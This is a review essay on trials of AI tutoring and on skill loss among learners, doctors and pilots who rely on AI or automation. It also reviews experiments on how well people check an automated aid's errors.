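*Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI that advises the tutor. The AI makes suggestions only when the tutor clicks a button during a chat. It then shows her three possible replies, each using a different teaching strategy, and she can edit one, ask for others or write her own. The pupil sees only what the tutor sends.

The trial ran from March to May 2024 with 783 tutors from an American tutoring company and 1,013 pupils, mostly aged about 8 to 12, whose maths was below the level expected for their grade. A randomly chosen 388 of the tutors had access to the tool. At the end of a session, pupils could take a short test called an exit ticket, which they had to pass before moving on to the next topic. They passed in 66% of sessions with tutors who had the tool and 62% of sessions with tutors who didn't, a statistically significant difference.

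Wang and colleagues estimate that pupils were 14 percentage points more likely to pass in sessions where the tutor used the AI tool, which implies that tutors used it in fewer than a third of sessions. The 14-point estimate may be too high because it assumes that having the tool made no difference in the other sessions. For example, a tutor could learn a good question from the tool and ask it again in a later session without clicking the button.

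The tool changed how tutors taught. In an analysis of about 241,000 messages, tutors with access had about 10% higher odds of asking pupils to explain their reasoning and about 10% lower odds of giving empty praise such as "good try". Wang and colleagues class asking pupils for an explanation as high-quality teaching and giving them one as low-quality. By that standard, the pacing edit in the Eedi chat made the message worse, although Wang and colleagues accept that a strategy's value depends on the situation.

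An exit ticket comes right after tutoring on the same topic, so it is weaker evidence of lasting learning than Eedi's question on a new topic. The original main outcome was a standardised maths test at the end of the year, on which the tool produced no significant improvement. Wang and colleagues moved their focus to the exit tickets because pupils kept switching between tutors with and without the tool, which left little difference between pupils to measure. That reason is sensible, but the change still weakens the evidence somewhat. Wang also worked part-time for the tutoring company, building the tool into its platform.

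The researchers estimate that a full year with the tool would raise test scores by 0.024 standard deviations, and that confirming this would take a trial of about 16,000 pupils. The estimate depends on an observed link between passing exit tickets and doing well on the test. Some of that link may exist because diligent pupils do well at both, in which case the true gain would be smaller. But the tool costs about $20 per tutor per year, so even a very small gain could be worth paying for.

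### How the gain depends on the tutor

Pupils of tutors in the lowest third of the company's quality ratings gained the most. They passed 65% of the time when their tutor had the tool and 56% when the tutor did not. With the tool, these tutors did at least as well as higher-rated tutors without it. If the three groups had similar numbers of sessions, the overall gain of 4 points implies that pupils of the other two thirds of tutors gained only about 1.5 points on average.

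A good suggestion helps a tutor more when the tutor's own next message would have been poor. For example, if a new tutor was about to write "try again", a suggested question about the pupil's second step could be a real improvement. An experienced tutor might have asked the same question anyway, and so has less to gain from the tool. This matches the pattern in *AutoAnalysis*, where people gained more from AI when it was better at the task than they were.

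*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys et al., 2026) also reports that AI support can be particularly effective for less experienced and lower-rated tutors. It found strong causal evidence in only 20 of more than 800 papers on AI in schools, so this conclusion rests on very few trials and probably relies partly on the Tutor CoPilot trial. That trial's published tests compare tutors with and without the tool within each group. They show that weaker tutors benefited, but it is less certain how much more they benefited than stronger tutors.

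Beginners are not necessarily the best people to supervise AI tutors, even if their teaching improves the most with AI. A beginner who approves every draft unread may teach much better than she would without the AI, but her checking adds nothing. An expert may gain less from the drafts but is more likely to notice when a question doesn't address the pupil's real difficulty. A school with inexperienced tutors could therefore see the largest improvement from AI and the weakest supervision of it.

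Wang and colleagues didn't test the AI alone either. In earlier work with the same company's chats, US teachers rated the model's replies above the tutors' original messages, which suggests it could do fairly well without a tutor. But in that work, language models also tended to repeat the same few strategies when no person chose one. A pupil might notice this repetition after ten replies, but it wouldn't show in ratings of single replies.

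### Trials in 2026

Eedi and Google DeepMind began a larger trial in April 2026. According to its registration, *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), each pupil stays in one of four arms for a whole term and takes a standardised maths test before and after. Pupils in one arm get written and recorded material, those in another get human tutors, and those in the other two get supervised AI, which in one arm is also given the pupil's past results and misconceptions. The plan was for 1,200 pupils, and Eedi says 1,525 took part in ten schools. Eedi promised results for summer 2026, but none seem to be public yet.

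This design avoids several problems of the 2025 trial, because the test is independent of the platform and pupils don't switch between kinds of tutoring. It will also test an explanation Groot gave for the earlier result. She attributed that result to detailed information about what each pupil had studied over the previous 20 weeks, but the instructions to LearnLM published with that trial contain little about the pupil beyond a year group and a predicted score.

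But a human tutor reviews every AI message in both AI arms, so the new trial can't measure what the review adds. It may also miss small benefits. The trial was designed mainly to compare the two AI arms, and even for that comparison, the planned number of pupils gave only a 59% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations. That difference is about four times the yearly gain that Wang and colleagues expect from Tutor CoPilot.

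*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) compared unsupervised AI tutors with human tutors. The study randomly assigned 2,383 people, mostly aged 18 to 23, to an hour of preparation for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate study, with an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. Everyone then took a test with new questions and no help. People with AI tutors improved by 6.15 percentage points more than those without tutors, and by 0.58 points less than those with human tutors (90% confidence interval from 2.18 less to 1.03 more).

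Northcutt and colleagues had decided to call AI and human tutoring equivalent if the whole interval for the difference fell within about 4 points of zero, a generous margin given that tutoring itself added only about 6. The interval was narrower than that and makes a loss of more than about 2 points unlikely. They showed equivalence for the maths questions but not for the verbal ones. The comparison seems to depend on a small number of human tutors, who taught by video while the AI tutors used text. The company that ran the platform did the study.

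In these trials, unsupervised AI roughly equals a human tutor and supervised AI may beat one, but this is weak evidence that supervision helps, because the students differed. University students preparing for an exam are more likely to put up with a long series of questions than 14-year-olds who have just got a question wrong in class, and the Eedi tutors stepped in most often during such series. Other studies of chatbots without a tutor have had mixed results. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a promising one and a harmful one by the same researcher. Reviews that pool such studies may not help much in judging supervision. For example, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) leaves out trials that compare AI with human tutoring or structured hints.

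### Teacher-guided sessions in Nigeria and Sierra Leone

A teacher can also supervise a whole class while pupils talk to the AI directly. The World Bank report *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a six-week after-school programme of this kind in Nigeria. Secondary school pupils practised English with Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4, while teachers guided the sessions. The AI's replies appeared on the screen without the teachers' approval, and with a room full of pupils the teachers can't have read most of them. They could still help a pupil who was stuck or point out a bad answer, which made them switches in Baum and Laux's terms.

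Pupils in the programme did 0.31 standard deviations better than the control group on the final test, and 0.23 better on the test's English questions. The English figure is the fairer comparison, because the rest of the test covered AI and digital skills, which the control group had less reason to know about.

The control group had its normal schooling and no after-school sessions, so the trial measures the combined effect of AI, a teacher's attention and several extra weeks of English practice. It is good evidence that the whole programme worked, but it can't show whether pupils would have learned as much from the chatbot without the teachers, which is the more important question for oversight. It also can't show whether they would have learned as much from the same teachers without the chatbot, which matters more to a school deciding whether to spend its money on AI or on more lessons.

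A 2026 trial in Sierra Leone comes closer to testing AI within ordinary teaching. Black Engineer's *Google and Fab AI Demonstrate AI's Impact on Math Education* reports that the trial covered 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes at 12 schools. For eight weeks, teachers used Guided Learning, a tutoring feature of Google's Gemini, in about half of their weekly lessons. Because they used it in existing lessons, extra teaching time is a less likely explanation for the gain than in Nigeria.

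Google, which makes Gemini, put that gain at 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. Converting gains into years can make a moderate effect sound enormous. If pupils in a struggling school system normally improve by 0.15 standard deviations a year, an improvement of 0.23 counts as a year and a half. Google also reported gains of 1.8 to 2.5 years for pupils who reached a target of 12 hours with the AI, but these pupils were not selected at random. Classes with a keen teacher or reliable internet probably reached the target more often, and might have learned more anyway.

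## What people can do after the tool is taken away

When a pupil uses a chatbot and no tutor reads its drafts, she is the AI's only supervisor. She has to check its answers using the skill she is still trying to learn. Trained professionals already have the skills their work requires, but they may lose them if a tool does that work every day.

### Practice with the tool, then a test without it

Experiments on what people can do after an AI tool is taken away usually have two stages. In the first, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the tool. In the second, everyone takes the same test without it. The difference between the groups in the first stage is the tool's effect on task accuracy, and the difference in the second is its effect on learning.

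Some experiments also test people at the start. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI help on request, then alone again. The first test shows whether people started out equally good, which is particularly useful when they choose how much help to get.

Ordinary records rarely show how people perform after the tool is taken away. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that data on AI use mostly show people applying skills they already have, and reveal little about whether they are forming new ones.

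### A chatbot for maths practice

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, tested two chatbots at a large high school in Turkey. Nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some practised with a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that had safeguards written with teachers' help, and some without AI. Everyone then took an exam without AI.

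The safeguards told the chatbot to give hints and not the answer. KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* gives the results for both chatbots, compared with pupils who practised without AI:

| | Practice problems solved | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Chatbot with safeguards | 127% more | No difference |

These percentages are relative to the control group. If pupils without AI averaged 50 on the exam, a score 17% lower would be 41.5.

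Practice scores can rise while exam scores fall. Suppose a pupil without AI tries ten problems, solves four and gets stuck on the other six. With the plain chatbot, she hands in six correct solutions, but she worked out only two and copied the other four. Her practice score is 50% higher, although she has made far fewer attempts of her own. In the exam, she can use only what she learned from those attempts and whatever she picked up while copying. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a 2024 preprint by Bastani and colleagues, gives a similar explanation, that pupils tried to use GPT-4 as a "crutch".

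The pupils were also poorly placed to catch the chatbot's mistakes. One group solved 127% more problems than the control group, and no group can solve more than 100% of them, so the control group must have solved fewer than 44%. Pupils with the plain chatbot must then have solved fewer than about 65%. So even with GPT-4, they got at least a third of the problems wrong, and some of those errors were presumably the chatbot's. In Huang and colleagues' model of checking, a worker who spots an error still has to redo the task herself, so her correction rate can't exceed her unaided success rate. These pupils would therefore correct fewer than 44% of the errors, even if they noticed every one.

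Pupils who used AI may not have realised how little they were learning. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that they were too optimistic about their learning, including the high achievers. A pupil who thinks she is doing well has little reason to try the next problem without the chatbot.

The safeguards seem to have prevented most of the harm, but it isn't clear which of them did so. The safer version gave away less of the answers, but it also had the correct solutions and so made fewer mistakes. Its users did much better in practice, but no better in the exam than pupils who had worked through the problems alone. With about fifty classes divided among three groups, the trial could have missed a small benefit, but the exam results show no sign of one in proportion to the improvement in practice.

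### A physics tutor that beat the class

In a Harvard trial from the same autumn, 194 physics students learned more, and in less time, from an AI tutor than from an expert teacher's class (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*). Over two consecutive weeks, each student learned one topic (surface tension or fluid flow) from the tutor and the other in class. *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (2024), the preprint, reported that the gain with the tutor was more than twice the gain in class.

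The class was a demanding comparison because it used active learning. Students worked on problems with their classmates while the teacher gave feedback, and the teacher mostly explained things after they had tried. According to KQED, students using the tutor worked through the same activities, and the tutor had the feedback notes that Kestin planned to use in class. It also had instructions to encourage students to think and try for themselves before it revealed an answer.

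This makes it similar to the chatbot with safeguards in Turkey. So we need to explain why there was a large benefit at Harvard and none in Turkey, rather than why one tool helped and the other did harm.

Much of the difference between the two results probably comes from what the comparison groups were doing. In Turkey, teachers had already taught the material, and the study compared practising with help to practising alone. At Harvard, the AI gave the lesson itself, and the study compared this with a group lesson. A class has to move at one pace, while a student with a tutor can spend longer on the steps she finds hard and skip those she already knows. A tool could easily teach better than a class for this reason and still be no better than solving problems alone after the class.

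The tests also measured different things. The Harvard students took theirs right after their first lesson on a topic, when they mainly had new ideas to understand, and a good explanation helps with that. Pupils taking the Turkish exam had to solve problems like those they had just practised, which favoured those who had solved the practice problems themselves. The trials differed little in length, with two lessons at Harvard and four sessions in Turkey, and neither shows what students remember months later or how they study once the tool is no longer new. Harvard students in a physics course may also be more willing than most teenagers to try a problem before asking for the answer.

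Reading an AI's solution doesn't necessarily prevent learning. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people, some of whom received worked solutions to maths problems that ChatGPT had written in advance. They improved by 17%, and people without help improved by 1.85%. Help written by human tutors produced smaller gains than ChatGPT's, but the difference was not statistically significant. People without help got nothing when they were stuck, which made it easier for the solutions to show a benefit. Still, the result suggests that the trouble in Turkey came less from seeing solutions than from being able to get one for every problem before trying it.

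### Programmers learning a new library

The same thing can happen to adults at work. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested programmers on a library (a package of ready-made code) that none of them had used. The library was for asynchronous programming, in which a program starts one job and works on others while it waits. Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study, had a commercial reason to hope for a result more favourable to AI. The 52 participants were mostly junior software engineers who had used Python at least weekly for over a year. They had 35 minutes to code two features, and half could use an AI assistant that could produce the correct code at any time. Then everyone took a quiz without AI.

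The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67% (p = 0.01). Anthropic calls this "17% lower", but the gap is 17 percentage points, which makes the AI group's score about a quarter lower. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be chance. So on average the AI group learned less without clearly saving time.

The largest gap was in debugging, or finding out why code fails. Programmers without AI made more errors during the task, including errors with the new library, and had to fix them unaided. Anthropic suggests that this taught them to debug. Debugging matters for supervision because a programmer who can't do it will struggle to review AI-written code. The assistant in this study was reliable enough that a programmer could finish the task without noticing that her debugging was weak.

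Recordings of the participants' screens showed six ways of using the assistant. The four people who handed over all the coding finished fastest and averaged 39%. The four who relied on the assistant to find and fix errors averaged 24% and were also slow. The seven who asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%. Two had the AI write the code, then asked it questions until they understood the result, and averaged 86%.

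The study does not show that people can avoid harm from AI by asking it the right questions. The three better patterns together averaged about 69%, slightly above the 67% average of the group without AI. But the study sorted the patterns into good and bad by their quiz scores, so the good ones were bound to score higher. The best half of the group without AI would also have scored above that group's average. Programmers who ask conceptual questions may simply be stronger or more curious. Testing whether the questions themselves help would require an experiment that randomly assigns people to ask them.

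### Who asks for help, and when the test comes

The logic-puzzle experiment has a similar weakness. Participants who asked for the simulated AI's help did worse once it was gone, and *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* associates the weaker results with help that replaced people's own reasoning. But people ask for help partly because they find the puzzles hard. The initial test can correct for some of this, but not for participants who start well and then get stuck on the harder puzzles. Since people used help more when it cost less, it would be fairer to compare everyone offered help at the lower cost with everyone offered it at the higher cost than to compare people who asked with people who didn't.

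People's choices about how they use AI are an even bigger problem for studies outside experiments. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for competitive programming, from 2018 to 2025. It tracked a pattern in their practice records that may indicate AI doing the practice for them. Users who showed more of this pattern improved more slowly, except those on the rosters of elite contests. Among newer users who reached a major university contest, those who shifted more towards the pattern had better results when working without AI. The paper explains this by saying that contests that ban AI select people who use it to add to their practice rather than replace it. That is plausible, but the records can't show how the same programmers would have done if they had practised differently.

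The Turkish pupils who relied on the plain chatbot may be closer to ordinary users than the Harvard students were. FutureEd mentions a separate Anthropic report that many college students appear to use AI to get answers. FutureEd also covers *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a June 2026 working paper not yet peer reviewed. Its findings support the same view.

There is much less evidence on whether learning lasts. Shen and Tamkin's quiz covered concepts that people had used only minutes before, and Anthropic says it is unresolved whether such scores predict long-term skill. The gap could shrink as the AI group uses the library again at work, or grow if they keep delegating. In the Eedi trial, pupils whose tutors supervised the AI did at least as well on the next topic as pupils with human tutors, but that test was also on the same day. The experiments so far make it likely that an assistant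 that supplies answers can reduce what a beginner learns in a session, but they don't show how much of that loss remains after a year.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

The most discussed evidence that AI might weaken a trained doctor's skill comes from colonoscopy. Detection software helps doctors find more adenomas while it is running. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked at what the same doctors found when it was off.

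Four Polish centres introduced the software at the end of 2021 as part of a trial, in which it was automatically switched on some days and off on others. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience. In roughly the three months before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients examined without it. The difference is 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and adjusting for patients' age and sex hardly changed it.

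If doctors did miss more growths, the extra ones they missed seem to have been mostly less dangerous. The number of advanced adenomas per patient stayed the same, and doctors found six cancers before and eight after. But these counts are too small to rule out a harmful change.

The study has no comparison group of doctors who never got the software, so other changes that winter could explain the drop. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that a busier schedule could by itself have made doctors miss more growths.

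The patients may have changed too. The later group was slightly younger, and doctors found adenomas in only 15% of patients under 60, compared with 36% of older ones. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age only as under or over 60, and they didn't know why more than a third of the patients had been referred. They stress that the later group also included more men and more sedated patients, which should have raised detection, but sedation made almost no difference in their data.

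The detection rate with the software on is another reason for doubt. It was 25.3% in the same months, lower than the 28.4% that doctors had managed before they had any software, although the difference was not quite statistically significant. If the doctors had only become worse at working unaided, the software should have made up for it when it was running. The lower rate makes more sense if something affected all colonoscopies that winter, such as workload or the mix of patients. It could also mean that doctors searched less carefully every day because they expected the software to do the searching.

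The fall was also uneven. The detection rate of the five female doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while that of the fourteen male doctors fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. Compared with what each group would have detected at its earlier rate, the women account for about two thirds of the missing detections. There is no obvious reason why AI would affect women more. The centre with the highest detection rate beforehand also had the largest fall, which is what regression towards the mean would produce.

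If the effect is real, trials of colonoscopy software may overstate its benefit. Doctors in those trials usually work with AI for some patients and without it for others, and Budzyń and colleagues suggest that working with AI may have lowered their unaided results. The unaided arm may therefore not show how doctors would perform if they didn't regularly use the software. In the Polish data, results on days with the software were 2.9 points higher than on days without it during the same months, but 3.1 points lower than in the period before it arrived.

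### Replies and later colonoscopy studies

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, prefer to call the change skill reallocation. When a tool reliably takes over part of a job, people practise that part less and attend to others. An endoscopist might spend less effort watching every frame and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or judging which growths matter. This could benefit patients while the software works. But exposing more of the wall should also help a doctor find adenomas unaided, and in Poland she found fewer.

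Another letter, by Levartovsky and Kopylov, cites an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors using AI moved their eyes less over the image and more often mistook normal tissue for polyps. They infer that doctors wait for the software's marks instead of searching. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their study as generating hypotheses and call for trials to test whether the effect is real.

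A longer study in Japan, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), found that detection without the software did not decline between 2021 and 2023. The study took place at one centre, where half of the rooms had the software, and compared 2,356 patients examined with it to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. Doctors who were good at finding adenomas beforehand seemed to improve.

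This study wasn't randomised either. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noted that doctors found more invasive cancers without the software than with it, and they suggest that its marks distract doctors with trivial growths. *Reply to Henry and East* gives the numbers as 31 without the software and 16 with it, and answers that these cancers averaged 2 cm across, so doctors would hardly need software to see them. The two groups of patients probably differed in some way the researchers hadn't measured. That is a reasonable defence of the software, but it also weakens the study's reassuring result, since the patients examined without it could also have changed over the years.

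Sánchez found direct evidence on clinicians' skill after exposure to AI only in the Polish study, which gives too narrow a picture. There is also the Japanese study, and *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* mentions a prospective trial that found neither improvement nor deskilling. The evidence from colonoscopy is inconsistent, and the Polish result is more a warning that deserves a proper trial than an estimate of how much skill doctors lose.

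### What airline pilots kept

Pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying, about three quarters of it in aircraft with a flight management computer, which directs the autopilot along the planned route. Each pilot flew with various parts of the automation on and off. An experienced copilot carried out routine tasks but didn't point out problems.

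Bainbridge expected skills, including physical ones, to fade without practice. Only two of these 16 pilots said they even sometimes practised flying with both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer, switched off. Yet they could still handle the aircraft fairly well. When they flew the arrival by hand from the basic instruments, they missed 15% of their speed targets by more than 10 knots, compared with 8% on autopilot, but the difference was not significant. They had more trouble with speed in the busy minutes after abandoning a landing, when they missed 12 of 32 targets in one of the two conditions flown by hand.

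They did much worse at the thinking that goes with flying by hand:

| Task | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Set the final approach course without the flight management computer | 4 of 16 |
| Identify the point where they had to abandon the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Fly the published heading afterwards | 6 of 16 |
| Keep to the assigned altitude when their own altimeter was wrong | 12 of 16 |
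| Avoid the stall warning when every airspeed reading was wrong | 15 of 16 |

All 16 pilots noticed that something was wrong with the altimeter, but five didn't compare it with the others in the cockpit, and all five strayed from their altitude. Making that comparison is similar to supervising AI, which also requires doubting one source and looking for another. The airspeed failure was harder because no reading in the cockpit was reliable. Half of the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times, and only five added thrust after the first warning.

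Pilots whose minds wandered more during the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues think that pilots who follow what the automation is doing keep their navigation skills, while those who "set it and forget it" lose them. The study had only 16 pilots, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The correlation may also arise because less able navigators find it harder to follow the automation, and so think about something else.

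The study tested each pilot once, without an earlier score or a comparison group of pilots who fly without automation, so it shows which skills were weak but not whether they had declined. A decline seems likely in conventional navigation, because all 16 pilots reported considerable training in it at the start of their careers and none still practised it. It is less clear for handling failed instruments, because three pilots didn't report considerable training in this, and pilots who sometimes practised such failures with their airline did no better than the rest.

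Casner and colleagues compare their results with a 1971 study by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, which, unlike theirs, has an earlier score. In that study, pilots trained until they were proficient, then stopped flying for four months. Their handling of the controls declined surprisingly little, but their memory for procedures and other cognitive skills deteriorated significantly.

Manual flying skills can fade too. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on an approach they flew by hand using basic instruments. Long-haul pilots flew it less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. But long-haul pilots make only a few flights a month, so they would land less often even if their aircraft had no autopilot. The result is therefore good evidence that practice matters, but weaker evidence that automation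 caused the lack of practice.

### Never learned, lost, or not trying

A low score without the tool can mean that the person never learned the skill, lost it, or still has it but isn't trying as hard. People often call all three deskilling.

The experiments with beginners are the best evidence that AI can stop people learning. Bastani and colleagues, and Shen and Tamkin, randomly assigned who had the AI, and the material was new enough that participants had little existing skill to lose. Part of the gap in test scores could still be due to a lack of effort. A pupil who has got used to asking the chatbot may give up sooner in the exam on a problem that she could have solved. Paying people for correct answers on the final test, or recording how long they spend on each question, would help to distinguish reduced effort from reduced learning.

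To show that experts lose skill, a study needs their scores from before and after a long period with the tool, and a similar group that worked without it over the same time. Budzyń and colleagues had the earlier scores but no comparison group. *Flying the Needles* compared two groups but tested each pilot only once, and Casner and colleagues had neither earlier scores nor a comparison group. The 1971 pilots did lose skills, but they had stopped flying completely, whereas an airline pilot who watches the automation closely still gets some practice in navigation.

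Effort can drop at once, which may be why doctors in the kidney trial gave worse first answers when they knew that GPT-5's suggestion was coming. Budzyń and colleagues cite a mammogram experiment in which readers detected significantly less when they expected AI support. A change in effort or habits would also explain the Polish result better than a loss of skill, because three months is, as Osmani says, a very short time for a doctor with decades of experience to lose an ability.

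A trial could distinguish these explanations by taking the software away for good and telling the doctors so. If their detection recovered within days, they had been trying less hard or had changed how they searched. If it took months of practice to recover, they had lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues recommend randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works for one period with the tool and another without it. That design is good at detecting a change in effort, which should disappear soon after the switch. It is less suitable for measuring lost skill, because doctors who start with the tool may still be out of practice during the period meant to measure their unaided work. To measure lost skill, some doctors would have to work without the software for the whole trial.

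## Experiments that change how the checking is done

Checkers take years to build their skill, but an employer can change the checking procedure within a day, for example by adding a second checker or hiding the AI's answer until the checker has given their own. An experiment that tests such a change has to give everyone the same tool and vary only the supervision. The change helps if it raises the correction rate or lowers the false-correction rate, and otherwise only takes up time.

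### A second person, a prompt and an order

In a second experiment with the simulated cockpit, Skitka gave all 144 students the automated aid. Over four flights, the aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. Forty-eight students flew alone and the other 96 flew in pairs. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed the buttons, while the co-pilot helped watch for events and did multiplication problems in place of a real co-pilot's other duties.

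Half of the crews saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid. Each crew also had one of three kinds of training. Some learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and others learned that they had to. A third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

On average, crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. The second person, the "Verify" prompt and the order to verify made no significant difference to either number.

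The result for pairs is informative even though the experiment was fairly small. If both students had watched equally well and independently, pairs would have missed about 1.5 fewer events than students flying alone, and an experiment with 48 crews of each kind would almost certainly have detected that difference. But it could easily have failed to detect a reduction of half an event. Skitka mentions earlier research in which people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone, so the students may have left some of the watching to each other.

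Teaching students about the two kinds of error did seem to help. They followed 2.59 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after the usual training and 3.31 after the order to verify. They corrected 57% of wrong instructions, compared with 36% after the usual training. The teaching had no effect on missed events.

The evidence for this benefit is weaker than the report suggests. Skitka gives an F statistic of 12.80, which compares the differences between groups with the variation within them, but the report's averages and standard deviations imply about 3.8. That would still be significant (p ≈ 0.03). On those figures, teaching people about the errors probably works better than the usual training, but its advantage over ordering them to verify could be due to chance. Skitka also counted only the two kinds of error, so the experiment doesn't show whether the better-trained students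 rejected more of the aid's correct instructions.

### Why missed events are harder to guard against

A student who gets a wrong instruction knows when to check and roughly where to look. If the aid reports that a gauge is in the red zone, she can look at that gauge. When the aid misses an event, nothing on its display changes, so she will notice the event only if she happens to be watching the right gauge.

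Catching events that the aid misses also takes far more checking than verifying its announcements. In Skitka's first experiment, the aid made about 12 announcements per flight, so a student could verify them all with about 12 checks. But a gauge stayed in the red zone for only ten seconds, so to be sure of catching every unannounced event, she would have had to look at all the gauges about 50 times per flight while steering. The "Verify" prompt couldn't help with unannounced events because it appeared only when the aid announced something.

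The same is true of AI drafts. A tutor can check each statement in a draft, but to notice what it leaves out, she has to study the pupil's answer herself, which is much of the work the draft was meant to save.

### Accountability, and seeing the tool fail

Making people answerable for their work may not make them check more, either. In an experiment with professional pilots, varying how accountable they were for their performance in simulated flights had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more often and make fewer errors. But the researchers found this in an analysis after the fact, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. If so, an airline can't produce the same care by telling pilots they will have to justify their decisions.

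The pilots also tended to remember seeing expected signs that weren't there. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes two experiments that show how this can happen. Engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule and had to diagnose any faults and order the right repairs. They had to click on a reading to see it, so the computer recorded which readings they checked.

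In the first experiment, 42 students had an automated aid that suggested diagnoses, and 14 worked without one. The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. When the aid was correct, students who had it identified almost every fault, while students without it identified 91%. But 18 of the 42 accepted the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 unaided students identified that fault correctly.

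This is a rare example of synergy. If everyone who rejected the aid's wrong diagnosis found the right one, students with the aid were right about 98% of the time over the 19 faults, compared with 95% for the aid alone and 91% for unaided students. Checking helped because the readings gave a definite answer, so students almost never rejected a right diagnosis.

Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened all the readings that would have shown it was wrong. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". Only the students who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading. A record that a reviewer opened the evidence therefore doesn't prove that she took it in.

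In the second experiment, 88 students used the most automated version of the aid, which also carried out repairs once they approved them. The aid gave 44 of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When it gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 2 of these 44 students followed it (4.5%), compared with 9 of the 44 who had never seen it fail (20.4%). Manzey and colleagues report p < 0.03, but an exact test for such small counts gives about 0.05.

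Students who had seen the aid fail opened 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for the others, without taking detectably longer. All the students had been told beforehand that the aid could be wrong, so seeing it fail seems to have had an effect beyond that of the warning. The students who had seen a failure kept checking thoroughly even after their trust in the aid had largely recovered. But the sessions lasted a few hours at most, and the effect might fade over months in which the aid is always right.

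Questions afterwards supported the idea that people can look at a reading without taking it in. Of the 11 students who followed the last wrong diagnosis, 5 had opened all the necessary readings, but 4 of those 5 couldn't recall them correctly. Three reported the normal reading that the aid's diagnosis implied, when the real one was much lower.

### Physicians given wrong advice

Researchers can also plant errors in an AI's suggestions during a clinical trial. In 2025, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in using AI. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes how the physicians worked through six fictitious cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). The suggestions were error-free for one group and contained clinically significant errors for the other. About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, and those given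 the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

So 20 hours of training did not make the physicians immune to wrong advice. The trial doesn't show whether the course helped, because everyone had taken it. It also had no group working without AI, so the difference in scores combines the harm from wrong advice with the benefit the other group got from right advice, and only the harm is automation bias.

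Experience seems to offer some protection against wrong AI suggestions, but perhaps not enough. Sánchez describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 45.5% of the time, compared with 19.8% for inexperienced ones.

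Even when the suggestion was right, each group gave the right rating only about 80% of the time. Applying the draft-approval formula to the last 40 mammograms gives an accuracy of about 62% for inexperienced radiologists and 71% for very experienced ones. Accepting every suggestion would have given 70%, so only the very experienced radiologists did better by checking, and their advantage is too small to distinguish from chance. These figures count a disagreement between neighbouring categories as an error, although it might not change the patient's care.

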